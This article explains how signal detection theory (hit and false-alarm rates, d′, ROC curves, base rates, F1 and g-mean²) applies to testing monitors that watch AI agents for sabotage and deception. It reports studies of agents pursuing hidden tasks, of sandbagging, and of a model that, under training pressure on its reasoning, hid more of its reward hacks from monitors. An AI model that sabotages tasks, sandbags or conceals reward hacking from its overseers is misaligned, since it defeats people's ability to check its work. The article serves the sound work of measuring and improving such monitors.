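# Signal detection theory and the evaluation of AI sabotage and deception monitors

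## What does a test of an AI monitor measure?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer decides, on uncertain evidence, whether a signal is present. It gives separate measures of how well the observer can tell a signal from its absence and how much evidence the observer requires before reporting one, which a plain accuracy figure combines. The psychologist John Swets borrowed the idea from radar experts of the Second World War, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. Acoustics Today (2021) places the formal work at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote papers there on the mathematics of ideal detection, and Spike Tanner applied the ideas to psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensations relate to stimuli. David Green and Swets developed this work into a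 general theory, and researchers still cite their 1966 book for it.

AI developers now have a detection problem of the same form. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks by running commands and editing files, may sabotage its task or deceive the people it works for. A monitor judges whether the agent's output or reasoning shows such misbehaviour. The monitor can be another model, a person, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the agent's network. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly serve as monitors. One core use is to block an agent's action before it does harm. Test results are the basis for deciding whether to rely on a monitor, but they also depend on things other than the monitor.

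### From transcripts to a single figure

A typical test uses a set of transcripts, each recording one AI task. Some contain the misbehaviour, usually because the researchers instructed a model or asked a person to commit it. These are labelled as attacks, and the rest as honest. The monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score without access to these labels. The researchers choose a threshold, count every score at or above it as an alarm, compare the alarms with the labels, and report one figure.

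In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on agents in simulated computer systems. Every agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs it also had instructions to complete a hidden task that the user had not asked for. The monitors scored individual steps of a run, and once an agent had begun the hidden task, every later step counted as an attack. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) used people as both saboteur and auditors. One researcher ran ten AI safety experiments honestly, then reran them with the aim of reaching a false conclusion, which produced 10 honest and 12 sabotaged records. Twenty-five auditors, with AI help and 90 minutes of working time per record, estimated the probability of sabotage from 0% to 100%.

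The main figure in both studies was the AUC, a measure of ranking explained below, on which guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe reached 98.7%, and Shenoy and colleagues' auditors reached 59%. The tasks differed too much for these figures to serve as a comparison of probes with people. An agent pursuing a hidden task has to issue commands unrelated to the user's request, whereas the sabotaging researcher could pick a weak training procedure and write it up as an honest choice.

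Results also depend on what the monitor can read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists the possible inputs as the agent's actions, its outputs, its neural activations (the numbers that a probe reads) and its chain of thought (the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer). Across 13 evaluations, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors given only actions and final outputs. OpenAI therefore treats monitorability as a property of the agent as much as of the monitor, though it also plots the result as a single number per model. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately withheld the reasoning from their text monitors because they expect future models' reasoning to become less informative.

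### Scores and verdicts

Some monitors only report whether they have raised an alarm. Their training and instructions set the threshold internally, so a test yields a single pair of numbers, the share of attacks caught and the share of honest work flagged. Without further assumptions, that pair isn't enough to predict how the monitor would perform at a higher or lower threshold.

When a monitor returns scores, its users choose the threshold, and they can change it later and recompute both shares without running anything again. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies signal detection theory to language models answering factual questions, and describes each level of confidence as a virtual criterion, or threshold, that adds one more point of measurement. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors also gave scores, since a stated credence of 54% can count as an alarm or not, depending on where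 the researchers set the threshold.

A monitor's scores are useful only if they are fine-grained in the range where the alarm threshold will be set. Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted to compare monitors at thresholds where no more than 1% of honest steps raised an alarm. One monitor, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the maximum score of 100 so often that on two of the three agents even the strictest threshold flagged more than 1% of honest steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also failed this condition, because it refused, or its provider blocked, about 5% of the requests on honest steps, and the researchers scored each refusal as maximum suspicion. That choice is defensible, since a step that nobody has checked probably deserves a look, but it means that a good part of this monitor's false alarms came from refusals and provider filters and had little to do with its judgement of sabotage.

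### Four outcomes and two curves

Once the monitor has a threshold, each transcript produces one of four outcomes. If the transcript contains an attack, flagging it is a hit and failing to flag it is a miss. If the work is honest, flagging it is a false alarm and not flagging it is a correct rejection. Two rates summarise these outcomes. The hit rate, H, is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, also known as recall or the true positive rate in machine learning and sensitivity in medicine. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of honest transcripts that the monitor flags. Each rate is calculated within one class, so changing the proportion of attacks in a test does not by itself change either rate. It does change overall accuracy and the share of alarms that are real.

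A hit requires only the right verdict, so a monitor can score one without identifying what went wrong. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had 155 chances to name a specific act of sabotage and fully identified it in 27.

*Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains H and F to students using two overlapping spreads of evidence in the decision-maker, one produced by signal and the other by noise. For a monitor, transcripts can be placed on a line from least to most suspicious. The honest ones form a bell curve, with odd-looking but innocent work in its right tail. Attacks form a second bell curve further right, and the well-hidden ones are in its left tail. The monitor raises an alarm for every transcript to the right of a threshold. Because the curves overlap, no threshold avoids both misses and false alarms, and moving it reduces one only by increasing the other.

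Two numbers describe this picture. Discriminability, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z uses the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It converts a proportion into the point below which that proportion of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1. About 1% lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so z(0.01) is about −2.33.

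The formulas for d′ and c follow from placing the honest curve's mean at 0, the attack curve's mean at d′ and the cut at t. The share of honest work above the cut is F, so z(F) = −t. The share of attacks above the cut is H, and because the attack curve's mean is d′ higher, z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives c = t − d′/2, the distance of the cut from the midpoint between the means. A positive c therefore means that the monitor raises fewer alarms than it would with the cut at the midpoint, and a negative c means that it raises more.

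The running example from here on is a monitor with d′ = 3 whose users set the threshold so that it flags 1% of honest transcripts. Then z(F) = −2.33 and z(H) = 3 − 2.33 = 0.67, so the hit rate is about 75%. The criterion is about 0.83. The best current monitors perform about this well on staged attacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes flagged 73% of the attack steps of Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese open-weight model.

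Shenoy and colleagues' auditors are at the other end of the range. When a credence of 54% or more counted as an alarm, they caught 51% of sabotage and flagged 31% of honest records. When the threshold was 30%, they caught 82% and flagged 73%. The formulas give d′ of about 0.5 at the higher threshold and 0.3 at the lower one, a difference that means little with 104 audits, while c falls from about +0.2 to −0.8. Nearly all of the gain in hits therefore came from a greater readiness to flag any record, which the hit rates alone would not show.

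Conversely, models with similar accuracy can behave very differently. In Dong and colleagues' work on whether language models know when to use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on each class) of 0.65 and 0.64. The Gemma model rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while the Phi model called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The models discriminated about equally well but had opposite criteria, so they need opposite remedies, and accuracy alone doesn't show which remedy a model needs.

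The formulas for these quantities assume bell curves of equal width, but Cacioli found clearly unequal widths in all three language models tested. Cacioli also treats the theory as a way of measuring performance and does not claim that a model contains anything like a sensory signal. The formulas fail for a perfect score, because z(1) is infinite. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested language models on telling AI-written texts from human ones, uses a common correction that adds half a case to each count of alarms and one case to each total, so that 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 98%. The value of c also depends on the test because, as Dong and colleagues point out, the midpoint between the curves depends on which examples a benchmark contains. A c of 0.8 on one set of transcripts and 0.3 on another therefore need not mean that a monitor has become less cautious about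 raising alarms.

### The ROC curve

Moving the criterion from far right to far left takes a monitor from flagging nothing to flagging everything. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) plots the hit rate, H, against the false-alarm rate, F, at every position of the criterion. If a monitor cannot discriminate, its curve is the diagonal, where H equals F. The better a monitor discriminates, the more its curve bows towards the top left corner, where a monitor would catch every attack and flag nothing honest. Changing the criterion moves a monitor along its curve, while changing its discriminability puts it on a different curve.

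AUC, the area under this curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest transcript, with ties counting half. Under the equal-width assumption, discriminability is d′ = √2 × z(AUC). The running example has an AUC of about 0.98, and the auditors' AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3.

AUC averages over every possible threshold, so, as Cacioli notes, it contains no information about the one in use. Most of the area also comes from false-alarm rates that no developer would tolerate. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results show that monitors with similar AUCs can differ widely at a low false-alarm rate. In SHADE-Arena, one of their two sets of simulated environments, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7% and the strongest text monitor had 97.7%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, their best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage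 points more of the attack steps than Kimi K3, the main language model they used as a monitor.

### Where the best threshold lies

The theory also gives the threshold that an ideal observer would choose, meaning one that makes the best possible use of imperfect evidence. At each point on the evidence line, compare the heights of the two curves. Their ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is from an attack than from honest work, and for two bell curves of equal width it comes to exp(d′x − d′²/2) at evidence x. An alarm is worth raising when this ratio exceeds a value β:

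β = (odds against an attack) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Taking logarithms and solving for x puts the best threshold, measured from the mean of the honest curve, at

d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the same rule as ln(β)/d′, with the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. Each cost is the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision on one kind of case, attack or non-attack. Because the rule takes a logarithm, the base rate (the share of cases that are attacks) and the costs contribute separate terms that are added, so one can cancel the other.

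Applied to the running example's d′ of 3, the rule gives these results:

| Base rate of attacks | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 10% | equal | 2.23 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 2% | equal | 2.80 | 58% | 0.26% |
| 0.1% | equal | 3.80 | 21% | 0.007% |
| 2% | 10 times | 2.03 | 83% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 49 times | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |

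If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a fall in the base rate of attacks from 50% to 2% cuts the best observer's hit rate from about 93% to 58%, even though the observer can tell attacks from other transcripts as well as before. Suppose 10,000 transcripts arrive, of which 200 are attacks. An observer who kept the old threshold would miss about 13 attacks and raise about 655 false alarms, for a total of 668 errors. The best threshold is now stricter. It misses about 84 attacks but raises only about 25 false alarms, so it's rational to miss more attacks in order to reduce the total to 109 errors.

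In sabotage detection, the two errors are unlikely to be equally bad, since a false alarm may take up an hour of a reviewer's time and a miss may let a corrupted safety experiment stand. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a 2% base rate is the same as it would be at a 50% base rate with equally bad errors. So a drop in hits when attacks become rare does not by itself show that an observer is doing badly, because judging that requires knowing how bad each error is as well as the base rate.

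The same reasoning applies when the false-alarm rate is fixed in advance, as it often is in monitor tests. In the running example, the 1% setting is best only if β is about 12. Choosing it therefore amounts to treating a miss as roughly four times as bad as a false alarm if 2% of transcripts are attacks, and about 84 times as bad if 0.1% are.

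## How does the share of attacks change what an accuracy figure means?

The monitor in the running example flags 75% of attacks and 1% of honest transcripts, whatever the mix of the two. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does depend on the mix. With x for the base rate,

accuracy = Hx + (1 − F)(1 − x)

Suppose a monitor catches 75% of attacks and correctly passes 99% of honest transcripts. On a test set that is half attacks, its accuracy is the average of the two, 87%, and its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is about 99%. If the same monitor reads a million transcripts, of which 100 are attacks, it catches 75 attacks and flags 9,999 honest transcripts. Its accuracy rises to about 99%, but its precision drops to about 0.7%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.99% on those transcripts.

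The table gives the steps in between. Its last column shows F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. Machine-learning papers often use F1 to summarize a classifier's performance in a single number.

| Base rate of attacks | Accuracy | Accuracy of never alarming | Precision | False alarms per hit | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.0% | 50% | 98.7% | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 96.6% | 90% | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.82 |
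| 1% | 98.8% | 99% | 43.1% | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 7.0% | 13 | 0.13 |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 99.99% | 0.7% | 133 | 0.015 |

The monitor is more accurate than a policy of never raising an alarm only when its true alarms outnumber its false ones. For these values of H and F, that requires a base rate above about 1.3%. At lower base rates, such as 1%, never raising an alarm is more accurate, so anyone choosing monitors by accuracy would use none.

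Precision follows from Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that an alarm is real = (H ÷ F) × odds that a transcript is an attack

An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds of an attack by 75. That is strong evidence, but it raises odds of 1 to 9,999 to only about 1 to 133. For an alarm to have an even chance of being real, H would have to be about 10,000 times F. With d′ = 3, the monitor's users could reach that ratio by raising the threshold from 2.33 to about 4.25, but the monitor would then catch only about one attack in ten. This calculation assumes that the bell curves keep their shape far out in the tails. A test with a few hundred honest transcripts can't check that assumption, because only about one honest transcript in 100,000 raises an alarm at the higher threshold.

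### Lie detection

Researchers who study lie detection found the same dependence. In experiments, most people lean towards believing what they hear, so they are right about truths more often than about lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls this the veracity effect and credits the idea behind it to Hee Sun Park. In the model they later built, overall accuracy is the accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus the accuracy on lies times the share of lies. This is the accuracy formula above, with lies in place of attacks. Accuracy therefore changes linearly with x, with a slope of H + F − 1. For someone who tends to believe people, H + F is below 1, so accuracy rises as lies become rarer.

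*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, by Levine, Clare and colleagues, reports three experiments that varied the share of lies, with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In all three, accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages, with an average correlation of 0.61. Whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched made no difference. Levine concludes that a finding about accuracy at one base rate doesn't generalise to another.

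The slope of the straight line shows which way a judge leans, but it is poor evidence about how well the judge can tell lies from truths. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply in a dispute with the researcher Judee Burgoon, attributes the base-rate effect to a truth bias that makes people insensitive to deception. The rival interpersonal deception theory holds that people do pick up on it. The slope does little to settle this disagreement, because the formula gives a sloping line for any fixed H and F that don't add up to exactly 1. The running example's monitor, for instance, discriminates very well and has a slope of −0.24.

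The same judges' accuracy can rise or fall as sabotage becomes rarer, depending on the alarm threshold. With the threshold at a credence of 54%, Shenoy and colleagues' auditors would have an accuracy of 60% if half the records were sabotaged and 69% if only 1% were. With the threshold at 30%, their accuracy would fall from about 55% to about 28%. These figures assume that the auditors would keep the same hit and false-alarm rates when sabotage is rare, which people searching for rare targets in luggage often fail to do.

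The polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, is a closer precedent for monitoring because US agencies have used it to screen whole workforces for a few spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an AUC of 0.90. A threshold that catches 8 of the spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees. A threshold set to fail fewer people fails only 39 loyal employees but passes 8 of the spies. The second threshold classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, against 84% for the first, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly and catch no spies.

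The committee also applied the same hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Depending on the threshold, 83% to 98% of the suspects who failed would be guilty, whereas 95% to 99.5% of the employees who failed would be innocent. The number of false alarms per hit depends on the base rate, the test's accuracy and its threshold, and the National Research Council found the base rate far more important than the other two. The ratio is about 1,000 times higher when 1 person in 1,000 is a serious risk than when 1 in 2 is. This follows from the odds rule, since the odds against guilt rise from 1:1 to 999:1.

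The committee meant these numbers as an upper bound. It thought field polygraphs could not reach an AUC of 0.90. Nearly all the available studies concerned specific incidents, many of them mock crimes, where the person has one definite thing to lie about. The committee concluded that the polygraph isn't accurate enough to rely on for screening employees.

A test with low precision can still be useful, however. The committee noted that medicine sometimes screens for rare conditions with imperfect tests, usually because a more accurate follow-up test exists, which the polygraph lacks. AI monitoring is probably better off than the polygraph in this respect, since a second monitor or a person can review a flagged transcript. If a second check upheld 90% of the running example's true alarms and 1% of its false ones, about 68 attacks and 100 honest transcripts would remain flagged out of the original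 million, for a precision of 40%. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. In practice, a second monitor may well flag the same honest transcripts as the first, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Measures that do not depend on the base rate

Precision is a useful figure for the people who have to review alarms, but it is a bad one for comparing monitors across test sets, and F1 inherits the problem. The blog post *CoT monitorability* rewrites F1 in terms of the two rates and the base rate:

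F1 = 2Hx ÷ [x(1 + H) + (1 − x)F]

The post describes several hypothetical models whose misbehaviour is equally easy to detect. For each model, the monitor catches 99% of the misbehaviour and flags 1% of honest work. The monitor's F1 is 0.99 for a model that misbehaves 90% of the time, but the formula gives 0.66 for one that misbehaves 1% of the time (the post prints 0.33, which must be a slip). A reader who took F1 to measure how well the monitor can oversee each model would conclude that the best-behaved model was the hardest to oversee.

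Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI rejected F1 and accuracy for this reason in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They wanted to compare different models, and the same model at different stages of training. These differ in how often they show the behaviour the monitor looks for, so a change in F1 might reflect only a change in that frequency. The researchers also point out that F1 ignores correct rejections. A monitor that flags everything can therefore get a high F1 if most of the test set is misbehaviour. At a base rate of 90%, its F1 would be 0.95.

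Any measure built only from H and F avoids the dependence. Three are in common use:

balanced accuracy = (H + 1 − F) ÷ 2

Youden's J = H − F

g-mean² = H × (1 − F)

In every row of the table above, the monitor in the running example has a balanced accuracy of 0.87, a J of 0.74 and a g-mean² of 0.74. Balanced accuracy is the accuracy the monitor would have on an even mix of attacks and honest work. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is 0 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Guan and colleagues chose g-mean², the squared geometric mean of H and 1 − F, because it equals the product of the two and so is low if a monitor does badly on either kind of transcript. Their monitors rarely flagged honest work, so their g-mean² stays close to the hit rate.

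The choice of measure matters beyond one paper. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released code for g-mean² in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* and said that OpenAI would report monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models as long as reading their reasoning remains an important part of its safety strategy. Researchers elsewhere have also adopted g-mean², and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses it as its main measure of how a model's reasoning changes during training.

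A case from Meta shows that using these measures can reverse a decision. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) asked how to choose a judge. They use "judge" to mean a model or person that labels other models' responses, for instance as violating a policy. They compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
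| Acceptable responses flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, although judge A has a clearly higher J. Judge B leads in accuracy because only 8.3% of the test set are violations. If each judge's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, judge A would be more accurate on any test set with more than about 27% violations.

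Collot and colleagues prefer J because they want to use the judge to find which models break the rules more often. The measured difference between two models' violation rates is, on average, J times the true difference. A true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as about 6 points with judge A and 5 with judge B. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

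J probably does not keep this advantage when violations are rare, though. The simulation drew each judge's hit and false-alarm rates at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, so many of its judges were far worse than any that a developer would consider. Judge A also has more sampling noise, because it flags more responses overall and its reported rates therefore vary more from sample to sample. Near a violation rate of 8.3%, this noise cancels almost all of judge A's advantage. The ratio of signal to noise, J ÷ √[y(1 − y)], where y is the share of responses flagged, is 1.55 for judge A and 1.53 for judge B. At much lower violation rates, judge B has the higher ratio.

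### What these measures leave out

For someone who wants to catch violations rather than count them, the choice between the two judges depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Judge A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than four times as bad. Accuracy and J both weight the two errors without regard to the harm they do. Accuracy weights them equally, while J divides each error count by the size of its class, so on this test set it treats one miss as being as bad as 11 false alarms.

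Collot and colleagues recommend setting a judge's threshold where J is highest, which implies an extreme trade-off when attacks are rare. In the running example, this threshold is the midpoint between the two curves, where the monitor catches 93% of attacks and flags 6.7% of honest transcripts. With 100 attacks in a million transcripts, moving there from the threshold that flags 1% of honest transcripts would catch about 18 more attacks and raise about 57,000 more false alarms. That is the right decision only if a miss is about 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss might be that bad if the attack would corrupt the training of the next model, but the developer should make that judgment deliberately.

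A measure that leaves out the base rate also doesn't reflect how much work a monitor creates for its reviewers. A monitor that catches 84% of attacks and flags 10% of honest transcripts has the same J and balanced accuracy as the running example, and a slightly higher g-mean². On the million transcripts, it would catch nine more attacks but raise nearly 90,000 more false alarms. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision or more false alarms, and advise readers to look at the underlying counts too.

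g-mean² has a further oddity. Flagging transcripts by tossing a coin gives a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as Guan and colleagues note. A monitor that caught 20% of attacks and flagged one honest transcript in 1,000 would score only 0.20, even though each of its alarms would multiply the odds of an attack by 200 and the coin's alarms would carry no information at all. The blog post on g-mean makes a related complaint, that a monitor which catches 64% of misbehaviour without any false alarms gets the same score as one that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of transcript.

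A measure that doesn't depend on the base rate can still be unreliable when attacks are scarce. The expected hit rate stays the same, but with only 10 attacks in a test, a true hit rate of 75% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. In most of its evaluations, OpenAI's team leaves out results with fewer than three positive cases, which is a low threshold.

Labelling errors distort test results more when attacks are rare. If labelling mistakes one honest transcript in 1,000 for an attack, the error hardly matters when half the transcripts are attacks. But in a set of a million transcripts with 100 attacks, about 1,000 honest transcripts are also labelled as attacks, and the running example's measured hit rate falls from 75% to about 8%.

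OpenAI's team ran into a version of this problem in a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), which compared a model's answers with and without a prompt that gave it a reason to sandbag. During one large training run, the prompt's effect shrank towards zero, and many of the wrong answers that the test still counted as sandbagging were probably ordinary mistakes, with no sign of sandbagging in the reasoning for a monitor to find. As a result, g-mean² appeared to fall, as if the model had learned to hide its sandbagging. When the team kept only problems where the prompt had a clear effect, too few remained from about step 600 onwards to report a score.

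### What a fall in alarms means

Once a monitor is in use there are no labels, and its users see only how often it raises an alarm. That rate, y, is the share of transcripts that are attacks and get flagged plus the share that are honest and get flagged:

y = Hx + F(1 − x)

Three unknowns determine y, the one observed number, so a change in y has several possible explanations. In the running example, the monitor flags 38% of transcripts when half of the transcripts are attacks. If the share of attacks halved to 25%, alarms would fall to 19.5%. They would fall to the same level if the share stayed at 50% but the hit rate dropped from 75% to 38%, for instance because the agent had become better at hiding what it was doing. The alarm count alone would not show whether attacks had become rarer or the monitor was missing more of them.

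When attacks are rare, the alarm count contains almost no information about them. With 100 attacks in a million transcripts, the monitor raises 10,074 alarms, and if every attack stopped, it would raise 10,000. A drop in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.99% would reduce the count by more than that, and an update that made the agent's honest work look slightly more ordinary could easily cause such a drop. Estimating the number of attacks from the number of alarms therefore requires very accurate values for both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

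Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives an example of a misleading fall. Google looked for reward hacks, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, in a small training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

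For a monitor that catches only the shortcuts a model admits to, those last two percentages mean the hit rate fell from about 89% to 64%. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the true number rose by about a quarter while the number this monitor would catch fell by about 10%. A cruder monitor that counted hacking-related words would have shown a 61% improvement. The gap between 10% and 61% suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention, or talked less about hacking on tasks where it took no shortcuts.

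The evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change is fairly good for a single case, because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure. The size and direction of the effect could differ elsewhere, since this was a small run that did not feed into any production model. Google could recognise the problem only because it had a second indicator, the solutions themselves, which did not depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

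## Which measures of a monitor's skill hold when the alarm threshold moves?

Balanced accuracy, J and g-mean² depend on the threshold, though not on the share of attacks. For the running example, Guan and colleagues' g-mean² is 0.87 at the midpoint between the two curves, 0.74 at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 0.46 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, although the monitor's scores are the same in all three cases. A developer who compares two monitors, or one monitor before and after an update, needs to know whether a higher value comes from a better monitor or only from a different threshold. The signal detection measure for this is d′, and machine-learning researchers mostly use AUC, but either can give the wrong answer.

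### Curves of unequal width

If honest and attack scores both form bell curves of the same width, the formula for d′ holds at every threshold and can be rearranged as

z(H) = z(F) + d′

When d′ is constant, the plot of z(H) against z(F), known as a zROC, is a straight line with a slope of 1. Moving the threshold moves the monitor along this line without changing z(H) − z(F), which equals d′.

Attacks may well vary more than honest work does, since some are blatant and others well hidden. Suppose the honest curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the attack curve has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. At threshold t, z(F) is still −t, but z(H) is now (μ − t)/σ. Writing s for 1/σ gives

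z(H) = sμ + s × z(F)

This is still a straight line, but its slope is now s, which is below 1 when attacks are more spread out than honest work. The difference z(H) − z(F) is no longer constant. It grows as the threshold becomes stricter and shrinks as it becomes looser. A measure called d_a corrects for this:

d_a = √[2 ÷ (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The second bracket equals sμ everywhere on the line, so d_a does not change with the threshold. When s is 1, d_a equals d′.

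Suppose two monitors both catch 75% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. One is the running example, with a slope of 1. The other has a slope of 0.6, so its attack scores are about 1.7 times as spread out as its honest scores.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, slope 1 | Hit rate, slope 0.6 | d′ calculated for the slope-0.6 monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 90% | 2.58 |
| 1% | 75% | 75% | 3.00 |
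| 0.1% | 46% | 59% | 3.31 |
| 0.01% | 24% | 44% | 3.56 |

The second monitor's d_a is 2.51 in every row, but its d′ falls from 3.31 to 2.58 if users loosen the threshold from a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to 10%. Anyone who assumed equal widths would conclude that the monitor had become worse at telling attacks from honest work.

The slope also affects predictions about stricter thresholds. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains an attack, and the users in the running example tighten the threshold until an alarm is as likely to be real as false. The hit rate would fall to about one in ten if the slope is 1, but to just under four in ten if the slope is 0.6. Both predictions are consistent with the test result of a 75% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, because a single pair of rates contains no information about the slope.

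### Slopes measured in people and in language models

Airport security provides good evidence that this matters in practice. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, gave 31 professional screeners 128 X-ray images of bags, half of them containing a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item. The screeners judged half the images as they would at the checkpoint. For the other half, they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten screeners who hardly changed how often they rejected bags, because the aim was to see how a real shift in criterion affects the measures.

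Among the other 21, the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. The hit rate rose from 79% to 90% for items the screeners knew from training, and from 58% to 71% for unfamiliar ones. But d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for the known items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for the unfamiliar ones. With the slope set to 0.6, based on earlier luggage studies, d_a did not change significantly for either type of item.

The fall in d′ was probably an artefact of assuming equal widths, because the instruction is unlikely to have made the screeners worse. They took longer over each bag, about 11 seconds instead of 7 when they correctly passed one, and extra time should help if it has any effect. Eye tracking also showed no significant change in how often they looked at the prohibited item.

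In a second experiment, 124 screeners rated their confidence in each decision, which let the researchers estimate the slope directly. The slope averaged 0.54 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.60). One explanation is that some prohibited items are much easier to recognise than others.

The slope need not always be about 0.5, though. Any slope other than 1 makes the ROC curve drop below the diagonal somewhere, where the observer would flag a larger share of harmless cases than of real targets. For a skilled observer this happens only at extreme thresholds, but for a weak one it would happen at thresholds people use, so Sterchi and colleagues expect the slope to approach 1 as skill declines. When a study has only one pair of hit and false-alarm rates per condition, Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating d_a with slopes of 0.5 and 1 to get rough bounds.

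The two thresholds for Shenoy and colleagues' human auditors show how wide these bounds can be. Both pairs of rates come from the same audits, so the auditors' skill cannot have changed. But as the threshold drops from a credence of 54% to 30%, their estimated skill falls from 0.52 to 0.30 if we assume a slope of 1, and rises from 0.35 to 0.77 if we assume a slope of 0.5. A slope of about 0.8 would make the two estimates equal, although a slope estimated from two noisy points is rough.

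Language models also have slopes below 1, at least when they judge their own answers. Cacioli put 8,000 factual questions to three models at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. The targets were correct answers, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. The two models trained to follow instructions had lower slopes than the one without that training.

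Before collecting the data, Cacioli predicted that temperature would shift only the criterion and leave AUC almost constant, but both changed. On one set of questions, the untuned Llama model's criterion c rose from −2.51 at the lowest temperature to −1.43 at the highest, and its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86. The share of questions it answered correctly fell from 59% to 34%, so the higher AUC did not come from greater knowledge. A higher temperature changes which answers a model gives, and therefore which cases it has to judge, and it also spreads out the evidence scores.

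For a monitor that reads finished transcripts, the cases stay the same at every temperature, so the effect may be smaller. The models tested were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and were answering trivia. Still, the result is a reason not to use temperature or the wording of a monitor's prompt to adjust the threshold. Changing the threshold on recorded scores is safer because it doesn't change the scores themselves.

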